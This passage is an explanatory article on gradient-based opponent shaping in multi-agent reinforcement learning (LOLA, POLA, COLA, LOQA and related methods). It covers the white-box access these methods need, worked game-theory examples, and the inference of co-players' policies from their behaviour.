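# White-box access in gradient-based opponent shaping and what it means for AI agents

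## What is opponent shaping, and what does white-box access mean?

Opponent shaping is a family of methods in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment. An agent that uses opponent shaping chooses changes to its own behaviour partly for their effect on how another agent will learn. Foerster, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI, the University of Oxford and elsewhere introduced the first gradient-based method of this kind, LOLA, in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017). They use "opponent" for any other agent in the game, including one that an agent would benefit from cooperating with, though "co-player" is a more neutral term.

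To calculate its own effect on a co-player's learning, a LOLA agent needs to know the parameters that determine the co-player's behaviour, what the co-player is trying to maximise, and how it learns. This knowledge is called white-box access. In an experiment, the researcher builds both agents and can give the LOLA agent this information. When different organisations build the agents, it is much less clear how one would get this information about another.

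### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeatedly

Most shaping research starts from the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation tested on two colleagues in 1950. Each player either cooperates or defects without knowing the other's choice. Foerster and colleagues use the payoffs below, with the agent's own payoff first in each pair. The best possible payoff is zero, which means the player loses nothing.

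| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Agent defects** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Defecting yields 0 instead of −1 against a co-player who cooperates, and −2 instead of −3 against one who defects. Defection is better by one point either way, so two players who reason this way get −2 each, when they would have gotten −1 each if both had cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only outcome from which neither player gains by changing its move alone.

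Repetition changes the players' incentives, because each can now reward or punish what the other did before. But if they know which round is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it, hence none in the round before, and so on back to the first. Game theorists therefore let the game continue after each round with some fixed probability, or count later payoffs for less than earlier ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, revised 2025) explains that the two methods are mathematically much the same. Foerster and colleagues use the second, giving each round's payoff 0.96 times the weight of the previous round's.

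The best-known strategy for the repeated game is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the co-player's previous move. It won both computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod made famous in the early 1980s. Against tit-for-tat, a player who always defects gets 0 in the first round and −2 in every later round, an average of −1.92 at LOLA's discount, while a player who always cooperates averages −1. Cooperating is therefore the better reply, and two tit-for-tat players are in equilibrium.

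Two players who always defect are also in equilibrium. The folk theorem shows that the repeated game has infinitely many equilibria, with mutual cooperation at any frequency from never to always, so theory allows for cooperation but doesn't predict it. Tit-for-tat is not the best strategy in general, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports growing doubt that it is, because part of its success seems to have come from the particular set-up of Axelrod's tournaments. In the shaping literature, it serves as the simplest example of reciprocity, which means cooperating if the co-player cooperates.

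### Why naive learners tend to end in defection

A learning agent starts with a policy, the rule by which it picks its actions, and adjusts that rule rather than starting with a strategy such as tit-for-tat. The policy depends on parameters, which in a neural network are the weights. In LOLA's version of the repeated game, the policy needs only five parameters: the probability of cooperating in the first round, and the probability of cooperating after each of the four possible results of the previous round.

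The agent's return is the discounted sum of its payoffs, and its expected return is the average of that sum over the chance element in both players' choices. Small changes to the parameters raise or lower the expected return. The gradient is the direction of change in which it rises fastest, and a gradient step is a short move in that direction. A naive learner does nothing but take such steps:

θ¹ ← θ¹ + δ · ∇V¹(θ¹, θ²)

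Here θ¹ and θ² are the parameters of the agent and its co-player, V¹ is the agent's expected return, δ is the step size, and the gradient ∇ is taken with respect to θ¹ only. The update treats θ² as a constant, although the co-player is adjusting it at the same time. OpenAI's *Learning to model other minds* (2017), the announcement that accompanied LOLA, says that, to such a learner, another learning agent is no different in kind from a tree.

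In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) derive what happens when two of them meet, for players who respond only to the co-player's last move. Such a player has one probability of cooperating after the co-player cooperated and another of cooperating after it defected. The first minus the second is the player's degree of reciprocity, *r*, which is 1 for tit-for-tat and 0 for any player who ignores what the other does. Suppose that cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by *c* and raises the other player's by *b*. If an agent cooperates one extra time, it loses *c*, and its co-player responds on average with *r* additional acts of cooperation, each worth *b*. The gradient therefore points towards more cooperation only if the co-player's *r* exceeds *c*/*b*.

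LOLA's payoffs fit this description. A player who cooperates loses 1 and gives the other player 2, and both players lose a further 2 in every round whatever they do. The threshold is therefore one half (Wolfe and Plotkin work with long-run averages, and LOLA's discount would raise it only to about 0.52). For a random policy, with each of the two probabilities drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, *r* is above one half in only one case out of eight, so from most starting points each learner does better by cooperating less. Once both have drifted to near-constant defection, there is no reciprocity left and no small step leads out, because a learner that cooperates more with a player who defects regardless only lowers its own payoff.

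The experimental results match the algebra. Foerster and colleagues' pairs of naive learners finished at an average of −1.98 per round, almost exactly the payoff for full mutual defection. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (2017) adds that constant mutual defection often has a larger basin of attraction than conditional cooperation, meaning that learning leads to it from more starting points.

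This is a tendency, and Wolfe and Plotkin also found a way to avoid it. In their simulations of 2,500 learners who all play one another, a population with identical step sizes ended in unconditional defection. When step sizes varied widely, the population reached a forgiving variant of tit-for-tat, because the slow learners were still reciprocating when it mattered. No agent in that population looked ahead at anyone's learning. However, this result is for a large population, and a pair of naive learners has no such group of slow reciprocators.

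### What LOLA does differently

In its announcement, OpenAI explains LOLA with two agents, Alice and Bob. Bob is a naive learner who computes his gradient against Alice's policy, so Alice can change what he learns by changing her policy.

If Alice's degree of reciprocity is 0.4, Bob gives up 1 and gets back 0.8 for each extra act of cooperation, so his next step goes towards defection. If her reciprocity were 0.6, he would get back 1.2 and his step would go towards cooperation. This could matter to Alice because she gains 2 from each extra act of cooperation by Bob. A naive Alice doesn't take the effect into account, since her calculation treats Bob's behaviour as fixed.

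A LOLA agent instead optimises its expected return after the co-player has taken one imagined learning step. Alice works out what Bob's step would be, how a small change in her own parameters would change it, and how that would affect her return. She adds the result, called the shaping term, to the ordinary gradient in her update. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, this term can favour reciprocity, because a reciprocating Alice makes it profitable for Bob to learn to cooperate. When both agents used the rule, most pairs learned something like tit-for-tat.

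A LOLA agent calculates how its own policy influences the opponent's next learning step. Foerster and colleagues contrast this with earlier work, in which the agent predicted the opponent's next parameters and chose the best reply to them without accounting for its own influence on them.

The shaping term values a change in Bob only by how much it benefits Alice, and the outcome may be lopsided if Bob does not shape in return. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe shaping as a way to reach mutually beneficial outcomes, but also a way to exploit other players.

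### Three kinds of access

The term "white-box" entered this literature as a criticism. In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) objected that most earlier methods assume "white-box access to an opponent's learning algorithm and reward". *Leading the Pack* (2023) names LOLA and four of its successors as methods that assume access to the opponent's parameters. Full white-box access therefore covers the opponent's learning algorithm, reward and parameters, and each has a different role in Alice's calculation.

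- **Parameters.** These fix Bob's present policy, the point from which his next step starts.
- **Objective.** Bob's payoffs determine which changes count as improvements for him.
- **Learning rule.** This turns the objective into an actual change. LOLA assumes a single gradient step, and Alice has to assume its size as well, a quantity known as the opponent learning rate.

An agent may have one of these without the others. A developer that publishes a model's weights discloses its parameters but can still keep secret what the next round of training will reward. Two trading programs may each be given the other's goal, profit, but have no access to its code. Foerster and colleagues acknowledged that an adversary's parameters are usually hidden, so they also tried a version of LOLA that estimates them from the co-player's moves. That version still took the payoffs and the learning rule as known,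 and OpenAI's announcement left inferring rewards and network architecture to future work.

White-box access has a different meaning in AI auditing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines it as full access to the system, including its weights, internal activations and gradients, with the ability to train it further. The paper classifies access to training methods, data and settings such as step sizes separately, as "outside-the-box" access. An auditor with white-box access in this sense could read the parameters but might still have to guess the objective and the learning rule.

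Two weaker kinds of access matter for shaping.

| Access | What the agent has | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | The co-player's parameters, objective and learning rule | Calculate how a change of its own would alter the co-player's next learning step |
| Simulation | The co-player, or a stand-in, to run through its learning many times | Try out ways of playing and keep those after which the co-player's learning turned out well |
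| Black-box | The co-player's moves in actual play | Estimate its policy and adapt, with no chance to rerun the same encounter |

Simulation access is easy to overlook because methods that rely on it are often called "model-free". In M-FOS, a method from Lu and colleagues, training begins with fresh parameters for both agents. The co-player then learns by its own rule, for 100 updates in the simplest games, and the shaper picks a new policy for itself after each update. At the end of the run, the shaper adjusts how it picks policies according to its total return, the co-player is reset, and the whole sequence repeats. The shaper never has to differentiate through the co-player's learning, but it does need a co-player that someone can reset at will. A shop, a rival firm or a foreign government is unlikely to meet that condition. In the simplest games, the M-FOS agent also read its co-player's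 policy directly, even though the method is called "model-free".

When an agent needs access also matters. Lee and colleagues' method uses information about opponents during training, against co-players the researchers built themselves. Once deployed, the trained agent uses only both sides' moves, its own payoffs and its own policy. A developer could provide this training access without help from the other agent's owner, as long as the training co-players resemble the real one closely enough.

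### Why access matters for AI agents

Foerster and colleagues developed LOLA partly because they expected artificial learning agents to take an active part in human society, dealing with people and one another where interests partly conflict. They wrote that a failure to develop learning algorithms from which reciprocity emerges "would lead to disastrous outcomes", but did not test this claim. Their example of self-driving cars suggests what a learning step might be outside the laboratory. A company collects data from its fleet, trains a new policy on it, and sends the policy out to the cars. If two companies did this on the same roads, each would learn next month partly from how the other's fleet behaved this month.

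The setting has since become less hypothetical. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026), by a team mostly at Google, describes a rapid shift from isolated AI systems to autonomous agents that interact. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) applies shaping to agents built on language models.

Whether LOLA's results apply to such agents depends on questions that its experiments settled in advance. Do interacting AI systems have white-box access to one another, or a close enough substitute? If not, could mutual transparency, where each agent can inspect or predict the other's decision-making, provide it? And what do the shaping experiments show about cooperation among advanced agents, some of which may recognise a repeated dilemma from its description and reason about it without taking a gradient step?

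## What must a gradient-based shaper know, and what happens when it is wrong?

Foerster and colleagues write Alice's calculation as one formula, and every part stands for something she has to know or assume about Bob. Some mistakes about Bob do her little harm, but others leave her worse off than if she had not tried to shape him.

### Deriving the update

As before, θ¹ and V¹ are Alice's parameters and expected return, and θ² and V² are Bob's. The symbols ∇₁ and ∇₂ stand for gradients with respect to θ¹ and θ². Where a naive Alice climbs V¹(θ¹, θ²), a LOLA Alice climbs V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²), with Δθ² as Bob's imagined learning step. If that step is small, she can approximate the new return by a straight-line extrapolation from the present one:

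V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²) ≈ V¹(θ¹, θ²) + (Δθ²)ᵀ ∇₂V¹(θ¹, θ²)

The last part multiplies the change in each of Bob's parameters by what a unit of that change is worth to Alice, and adds up the results. Alice then needs an expression for Bob's step. She assumes that he is a naive learner with step size η:

Δθ² = η ∇₂V²(θ¹, θ²)

To find out which way to move, she substitutes his step into the approximation and differentiates with respect to her own parameters. Both Bob's step and its value to her depend on θ¹, so the product rule gives two terms. LOLA keeps the one that tracks the change in Bob's step, and with Alice's own step size δ the full update is:

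θ¹ ← θ¹ + δ ∇₁V¹ + δη (∇₂V¹)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V²

The middle part is the ordinary naive gradient step, and the part after it is the shaping term. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (Hutter, 2021) calls the term that LOLA keeps "shape". It uses "anticipate" for the term that LOLA drops, which only adjusts to Bob's expected update.

Foerster and colleagues were interested in shaping, so they dropped the anticipating term and left its effect to later work. Letcher, Foerster and colleagues restored the term in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018), and also tested agents that anticipate but do not shape. These agents, which they call LookAhead, mostly defected in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, so LOLA's cooperation depends on the shaping term.

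### What each part requires

| Part of the calculation | What it measures | What Alice needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| ∇₂V¹ | What a change in each of Bob's parameters is worth to Alice | Bob's current parameters |
| ∇₁∇₂V² | How a change in each of Alice's parameters alters the slope that Bob climbs | Bob's current parameters and his return function |
| ∇₂V² as the direction of Bob's step | Which way Bob will move | Bob's learning rule |
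| η | How far Bob will move | Bob's step size |
| Δθ² as a function of Alice's new θ¹ | Which of her policies Bob will respond to | When Bob updates |

The shaper needs Bob's parameters because knowing exactly how he behaves is not enough. A gradient step changes parameters, and the same change can affect behaviour a lot in one network and hardly at all in another. In *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022) gave two networks of the same design different weights that produced the same policy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A single LOLA update gave them very different policies. LOLA also no longer found tit-for-tat when the researchers rewrote the five policy parameters in different coordinates, although every policy was still available. With neural networks in place of the five parameters, it often ended in unconditional defection.

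Their remedy, POLA, limits how much each update changes the agent's behaviour, regardless of how much the weights change. In its ideal form, POLA gives two agents with the same policy the same update. But this form also assumes that the co-player learns the same way. If Bob instead takes plain gradient steps in his weights, his learning depends on those weights, and POLA may predict his next step wrongly.

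Bob's return function determines the direction of his step. *Opponent Learning Awareness and Modelling in Multi-Objective Normal Form Games* (2020) examines games where each agent weighs several goals. It explains that an agent that does not know its opponent's utility function cannot infer which way the opponent will step, even if it knows the opponent's learning algorithm.

Errors about the opponent's learning rule seem to do less harm. Foerster and colleagues entered LOLA in a round-robin tournament against four older algorithms, including two kinds of Q-learner, which estimate the value of each action and do not follow a policy gradient. LOLA modeled these opponents incorrectly but still had the highest average return in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. It finished near the middle in matching pennies, where one player's gain is always the other's loss.

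Hutter describes the choice of η as a trade-off. If Alice sets it too low, the shaping term vanishes and she becomes a naive learner. If she sets it too high, she extends Bob's current slope far past the region where it predicts his path well. Hutter ran pairs of LOLA agents with a true step size of 1 in the ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation was the most likely outcome when the agents assumed a rate between about 1 and 10 for each other, so a moderate overestimate did no harm in that game.

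Letcher and colleagues point out a timing problem in LOLA, which treats Bob's step as a response to the parameters Alice is choosing now. If both update at the same time, Bob responds to Alice's old parameters, and her change doesn't affect him until the next step.

### Calculating the shaping term and estimating it

Alice can compute the shaping term without building the full matrix of second derivatives, ∇₁∇₂V², which would have a trillion entries if she and Bob were networks with a million weights each. She needs only the product of that matrix with the vector ∇₂V¹. To get it, she computes Bob's gradient ∇₂V², takes its dot product with ∇₂V¹ while holding ∇₂V¹ fixed, and differentiates the result with respect to her own parameters. This last step takes about as much work as computing another ordinary gradient. *DiCE* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2018) describes this shortcut for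 second derivatives in general.

Alice's harder problem is getting a V² she can differentiate. The repeated prisoner's dilemma with five parameters per player has an exact formula for the return, but in most other games she has to estimate the derivatives from sampled play. LOLA's estimator multiplies Bob's payoff at each step of an episode by two sums. One sum measures how the probability of Alice's actions so far depends on her parameters, and the other does the same for Bob. The estimate is correct on average over many episodes, but multiplying by both sums combines the randomness in both players' choices, so the estimate from any one episode can be far off.

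Foerster and colleagues therefore used batches of 4,000 episodes. Their LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat 81% of the time with exact derivatives and 66% with estimated ones. The DiCE paper introduced a better way to estimate derivatives, and its version of LOLA learned to cooperate using batches of 64, a size at which the original did not learn stably. Second derivatives remained harder to estimate than first derivatives. With 100,000 samples, the estimates had a correlation of 0.999 with the true first derivatives and 0.97 with the true second derivatives.

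With sampling, Alice does not need the formula for Bob's return, but she still has to see his payoffs and know the parameters that determine his choices. DiCE lets her look several of Bob's learning steps ahead, but for this she also needs a simulator, because she has to play sample episodes against Bob as he would be after each step. Zhao and colleagues also sample from a simulator, and their experiments assume full knowledge of how the environment responds to each action.

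A more recent method, Advantage Alignment, avoids second derivatives. An agent's advantage is how much better an action is for it than what it would get on average. According to *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026), the method adds to Alice's own advantage a term that multiplies her past advantages by Bob's present one. This favours actions that are good for Bob when things have been going well for Alice. The method is much easier to compute, but Alice still needs some estimate of Bob's payoffs, because his advantage depends on them.

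### A worked example: the ultimatum game

Hutter illustrates LOLA with a small version of the ultimatum game. A proposer has 10 dollars to divide and offers either a fair split, 5 dollars each, or an unfair one, 8 for itself and 2 for the responder. The responder always accepts a fair offer. It can accept or reject an unfair one, and if it rejects, both get nothing. Let *p* be the probability that the proposer makes a fair offer and *q* the probability that the responder accepts an unfair one. The expected payoffs of proposer A and responder B are:

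V_A = 5p + 8(1 − p)q

V_B = 5p + 2(1 − p)q

Suppose that *p* and *q* both start at 0.5, that every real or assumed step size is 0.1, and that the responder updates first. To keep the arithmetic simple, the derivatives below are with respect to the probabilities, whereas Hutter uses their log-odds.

For a naive responder, the slope of V_B in *q* is 2(1 − *p*). This is 1 at the start, so the responder moves to *q* = 0.6. A naive responder always learns to accept unfair offers more often, because two dollars are better than nothing.

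A LOLA responder also considers what the proposer will learn. The slope of V_A in *p* is 5 − 8*q*, so the proposer learns to be fairer if *q* is below 5/8, and faster the lower *q* is. Each unit of *q* lowers this slope by 8. Each unit of *p* is worth 5 − 2*q* to the responder, which is 4 at the start. The shaping term is therefore 4 × (−8) × 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.32. Together with the ordinary step of +0.1, this moves the responder from 0.5 to 0.28. The anticipating term would subtract another 0.02. The LOLA responder gives up some income from unfair offers to make them less profitable for the proposer.

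The proposer then updates. If it learns as the responder assumed, it moves to *p* = 0.52 against the naive responder and to 0.776 against the shaping one. The responder's expected payoff is then 3.18 if it was naive and 4.01 if it shaped. The naive responder would have done better not to learn, because staying at *q* = 0.5 would have earned it 3.40.

The table compares this with four situations in which the responder's picture of the proposer is wrong.

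| What the proposer really does | Naive responder (q = 0.6) | Shaping responder (q = 0.28) | Gain from shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns as assumed | 3.18 | 4.01 | +0.83 |
| Learns with a step size of 0.01 | 3.11 | 2.90 | −0.21 |
| Updates at the same moment as the responder | 3.48 | 3.22 | −0.26 |
| Does not learn | 3.10 | 2.78 | −0.32 |
| Gets paid whether or not the responder accepts | 1.96 | 1.45 | −0.51 |

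The most expensive mistake, in the last row, is about the proposer's objective. This proposer receives 8 dollars for every unfair offer, even a rejected one, so its true return is 5*p* + 8(1 − *p*). The slope of that return is −3 whatever the responder does, and the proposer moves to *p* = 0.2. The true value of ∇₁∇₂V² is zero, so the responder cannot influence what the proposer learns. The responder only loses money by rejecting offers, and it loses more than it would against a frozen proposer because this one makes more unfair offers as it learns. A responder could make this mistake even if it knew the proposer's current policy, learning rule and step size exactly.

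**The shaper must know whether the co-player learns at all.** If the proposer's policy is frozen, the best reply is to accept every offer. The LOLA responder can't detect this, because η is a number it was given, so it keeps giving up payoff for an influence it doesn't have. A second update would take it to *q* = 0.02 and a payoff of 2.52, against 3.20 for a naive responder. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) tests this situation by having the co-player stop updating partway through, so that the shaper has to recognise the change and switch from shaping to exploiting a fixed policy.

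The responder assumes that the proposer's step size is 0.1, but shaping still benefits the responder if the true value is above about 0.028. The responder could therefore overestimate the step size more than threefold and still gain. At 0.01, the proposer moves too little for the responder to recover what it gave up.

Getting the timing wrong delays the benefit of shaping in this example, which matters most in short interactions. When both players update at once, the proposer moves to *p* = 0.6 whether or not the responder shapes, because it is still responding to the old *q* of 0.5. After that round, the shaping responder is worse off than the non-shaping one. If both responders then kept their policies for one more step of the proposer's learning, the shaping one would be ahead, 4.45 to 3.56.

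A responder that wrongly believed the parameter *p* to be 0.9 would move to *q* = 0.20, not far from 0.28. The error matters little because neither factor of the shaping term depends on *p* in this game when the derivatives are taken with respect to the probabilities. If the proposer learns in log-odds, as in Hutter's version, the same nominal step changes *p* much less. At *p* = 0.5, the shaping effect is one sixteenth as large, and the responder has to assume a step size above 0.5 before LOLA makes it reject more offers. If it assumed 0.1, it would learn to accept more, like a naive responder. The responder's best course therefore depends on whether the proposer adjusts probabilities or log-odds when it learns, even though the proposer's behaviour is the same in both versions.

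These figures cover a single step in a game with one parameter per player, so the sizes of the gains and losses do not carry over to other games, but the difference between the kinds of error does. The responder can misjudge how fast the proposer learns and still profit, as long as the proposer responds to rejection by becoming fairer. If the responder is wrong about that, knowing the other quantities more accurately doesn't help.

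### When both agents shape

A LOLA agent models its co-player as a naive learner, so when two LOLA agents play each other, each agent's model of the other is wrong.

In the ultimatum game, a LOLA proposer's update assumes that unfair offers teach the responder to accept them. With the same step sizes as before, its shaping term is −0.08, and it moves to *p* = 0.696 against the shaping responder, instead of the 0.776 a naive proposer would reach. This lowers the responder's payoff from 4.01 to 3.65 and the proposer's from 4.38 to 4.16. The proposer does worse because this responder had just begun to accept unfair offers less often, not more often as the update assumed.

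Letcher and colleagues call such behaviour "arrogant" and built a game to isolate it. Two riders sit on a tandem facing opposite ways and pedal with forces *x* and *y*. Each does best if the forces cancel out, but each also finds it easier to pedal forwards, so the payoffs are −(*x* + *y*)² + 2*x* and −(*x* + *y*)² + 2*y*. Naive learners settle where *x* + *y* = 1, with a combined payoff of 0. A LOLA rider pushes harder because it expects the other to ease off in response, but when both riders use LOLA, neither eases off. For an assumed step size of 0.1, Hutter's formula for where they end up gives *x* + *y* = 1.31 and a combined payoff of about −0.82. As the assumed step size approaches one half, *x* + *y* grows without limit.

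Letcher and colleagues' method, Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS), weakens the shaping term whenever it would reverse the direction of LookAhead's update. Two SOS riders stay at *x* + *y* = 1. But in the ultimatum game, an SOS responder never learns to reject unfair offers, because LookAhead's update always favors accepting more. Hutter found that a LOLA rider exploits an SOS rider, so two people choosing algorithms for their riders would face a prisoner's dilemma in which both would be better off with SOS but each does better by choosing LOLA.

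Yet a wrong model of the co-player does not always hurt an agent. Foerster and colleagues' LOLA agent assumes that its co-player is a naive learner. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, it averaged −1.28 per round when this was true and −1.04 when the co-player was another LOLA agent. In the second case, each agent pushed the other towards reciprocity, which benefits both in this game. Foerster and colleagues also tested a second-order LOLA agent, which correctly assumes that its co-player is an ordinary LOLA agent. It averaged −1.17 and its co-player −1.14, so despite its more accurate model, it did worse than an ordinary LOLA agent did against the same kind of co-player.

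Two second-order LOLA agents are also wrong about each other, since each assumes the other is first-order. Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) found in *COLA* that raising the order further makes the agents' models of each other more accurate if the assumed step size is small, but less accurate if it is above a threshold that depends on the game. In the tandem game with a step size of 1, the predicted step roughly doubles with each further level instead of converging.

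Their alternative, consistent LOLA or COLA, skips the levels and looks directly for two update rules that are right about each other. If *f*¹ and *f*² are the steps that the two agents take from any given pair of parameters, and α is the step size that each assumes, the rules are consistent when:

f¹(θ¹, θ²) = α ∇₁V¹(θ¹, θ² + f²(θ¹, θ²))

f²(θ¹, θ²) = α ∇₂V²(θ¹ + f¹(θ¹, θ²), θ²)

Each agent then follows the gradient of its own return, evaluated after the step the other will actually take, which includes the other's own attempt to shape. Willi and colleagues represent *f*¹ and *f*² as neural networks and train them to minimize the difference between the two sides of each equation over many sampled parameters. The trained networks then update the agents' policies in the game. This method needs no derivatives beyond the second, and it can work where the sequence of ever higher orders does not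 converge.

Of the methods Willi and colleagues tested, only COLA reliably reached the fair split in the ultimatum game at high assumed step sizes. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, it came close to the best total payoff with a noisy variant of tit-for-tat. At low assumed step sizes, every method ended in the unfair split and in mutual defection. COLA did not eliminate LOLA's arrogance in the tandem game, however. Earlier work had attributed that behaviour to LOLA's false model of the co-player, but Willi and colleagues proved that consistent rules can also push the players away from the points where naive learners settle, and COLA did so in their experiments.

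Like LOLA, COLA needs access to the opponent's payoff function, parameters and gradients. It assumes that the co-player uses the matching update rule from the same pair, rather than learning naively. Willi and colleagues found that separate training runs tended to produce similar rules, but they also proved that the equations defining these rules can have more than one solution. Two developers who solve the equations independently could therefore produce agents that are each consistent with some co-player but not with each other.

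## Can the missing knowledge be inferred from behaviour?

An agent that cannot inspect its co-player can still observe its moves. Those moves depend on the co-player's policy, and how they change over time depends on its objective and learning rule, so a long enough record carries some information about all three. Researchers have made the most progress on inferring the policy. Most shaping methods take the payoffs as known and assume a learning rule.

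### Estimating the policy

In the version of LOLA with opponent modelling, Alice builds a model of Bob and gives it the parameters that make his observed moves most probable, a method called maximum likelihood:

θ̂² = the value of θ² that maximises Σₜ log π(uₜ | sₜ; θ²)

Here uₜ is Bob's move at time *t*, sₜ is the situation he made it in, and π is the probability that a policy with parameters θ² gives to that move. For the five-parameter policy of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Alice can compute the estimate by counting how often Bob cooperated in each situation. If he cooperated in 30 of the 40 rounds that followed mutual cooperation, her estimate for that situation is 0.75. If the policy is a neural network, she trains her model to predict his moves. Bob keeps learning, so she updates the model on his most recent moves. She then uses θ̂² in the LOLA update as if it were θ².

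Foerster and colleagues tested this in the Coin Game, in which a red agent and a blue agent collect red and blue coins on a small grid. An agent gets one point for any coin it picks up, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses two points. Taking every coin is equivalent to defecting. If both agents do this and are equally fast, their gains and losses cancel out, so each averages zero.

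Naive learners took coins of both colours indiscriminately, so about half of their coins matched their own colour. Over 10 training runs, LOLA agents that had access to each other's true parameters took their own colour about 80% of the time. LOLA agents that had to estimate the parameters took their own colour about 60% of the time. Their improvement over naive learners was roughly a third as large, and their training was less stable.

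These percentages are only a rough guide. Zhao and colleagues later reported that the original results cannot be reproduced because the code had bugs, including one that gave every contested coin to the red agent. The comparison between true and estimated parameters is probably more reliable than either figure alone, as long as both versions ran on the same code.

### Why the true weights stay hidden

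The LOLA agents could not have learned each other's true parameters by observing more moves. Foerster and colleagues point out that swapping a neural network's hidden units, along with their connections, doesn't change what the network does. Their networks had 32 hidden units, which can be arranged in about 10³⁵ ways, and an agent cannot tell from any record of moves which arrangement its opponent has.

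Rearranging the units would not change LOLA's shaping term, because the term adds up contributions from all of Bob's weights and the order of a sum doesn't matter. Differences of scale are more harmful. For example, a network with one hidden unit might multiply its input by a weight *w*, replace a negative result with zero, and multiply what is left by a second weight *v*. This network produces the same output for every input with *w* = 1 and *v* = 1 as it does with *w* = 3 and *v* = 1/3.

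However, the two networks learn at different speeds. A gradient step changes a network's output in proportion to the sum of the squared derivatives of that output with respect to each weight. For an input of 1, this sum is 1² + 1² = 2 for the first network and (1/3)² + 3² ≈ 9.1 for the second. If Bob has the second network and Alice models him with the first, she underestimates both his next step and the shaping term by a factor of more than four. In a larger network, the factor can differ from unit to unit, so she may also get the direction of his step wrong.

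Zhao and colleagues tested how much this matters in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Alice's model always reproduced Bob's behaviour exactly, as if she had unlimited data, and only its internal form varied. It was a plain list of cooperation probabilities, a neural network, or a list in altered coordinates, where changing one parameter also shifts the others. The table gives the probability that the trained agents cooperated in four situations.

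| Method and form of the model | After both cooperated | After only the co-player cooperated | After only the co-player defected | First round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA, plain list | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.93 |
| LOLA, neural network | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| LOLA, altered coordinates | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| POLA, plain list | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| POLA, neural network | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.97 |
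| POLA, altered coordinates | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.85 |

With altered coordinates, LOLA mostly defected, while POLA, which limits changes in behaviour rather than weights, learned something close to tit-for-tat. But LOLA did well when its model of Bob was a neural network, so a wrong guess about Bob's weights is not always harmful. Zhao and colleagues think this is because a naive co-player usually moves towards defection in every situation, whatever the form of its policy.

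The POLA paper also reports runs with opponent models learned from actual moves, using larger recurrent networks. In a prisoner's dilemma where the agents could remember the whole history, agents with learned models behaved much like agents with access to the true parameters. In the Coin Game, the agents with learned models reciprocated slightly less, probably because of noise in the estimates.

To do this, each agent watched 400,000 episodes (200 batches of 2,000) between policy updates. Each episode had 50 moves, for a total of 20 million rounds of play. If two companies' agents met 4,000 times between updates, each company would have one hundredth as many episodes to learn from. The agents also used the co-player's rewards to estimate how well it was doing, so only its policy was unknown.

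### Assuming a simpler co-player

Another approach is to describe Bob in a way that doesn't involve his weights or his gradient steps at all. Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues (2024), in *LOQA*, assume that he chooses actions according to their value to him. The value Q²(s, b) is the return Bob can expect if he takes action *b* in situation *s*, and his probability of taking it is a softmax over these values:

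π²(b | s) = exp Q²(s, b) / Σ exp Q²(s, b′)

The sum runs over all the actions *b*′ available to Bob. He is more likely to choose better actions, but no action is certain. Alice can influence Bob because the value of each of his actions depends on how she responds to it. She adds up the rewards he received after each of his moves, works out how those rewards depend on her policy, and changes the policy to make the actions she wants from him more valuable to him.

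In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, cooperating once lowers Bob's payoff by 1 and raises it by 2*r* in the next round, where *r* is Alice's degree of reciprocity. With LOLA's discount, cooperation is worth 1.92*r* − 1 more to him than defection, provided his later moves don't depend on hers. The softmax predicts that he will cooperate 44% of the time if *r* is 0.4 and 72% of the time if *r* is 1, which is tit-for-tat. Alice can therefore see a benefit in reciprocity without predicting any change in Bob's weights.

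This replaces the learning rule with an assumption about how sharply Bob responds to incentives. Doubling all the payoffs would leave the strategic situation unchanged but raise the predicted rate of cooperation against tit-for-tat from 72% to 86%. Alice also still needs to know Bob's payoffs, because she computes his values from his rewards. The main formula in *LOQA* even uses Bob's own value function, although Aghajohari and colleagues note that Alice could use her estimate of it instead.

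In a Coin Game on a three-by-three grid, LOQA trained in two hours, compared with eight for POLA. Its agents earned 0.30 per step with one another, close to the 0.35 that unconditional cooperators earn, and lost only 0.05 per step against an agent that always defects. LOQA also met the researchers' strictest standard for reciprocity in every run on grids of up to six by six, whereas POLA and M-FOS never met it on grids larger than three by three.

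However, the LOQA agents trained against current and earlier versions of themselves. Aghajohari and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot shape a co-player that doesn't act on values of this kind. Their experiments show that the assumption can produce reciprocal agents, but don't test whether LOQA can shape an unfamiliar co-player whose rewards are hidden.

### Shaping beliefs

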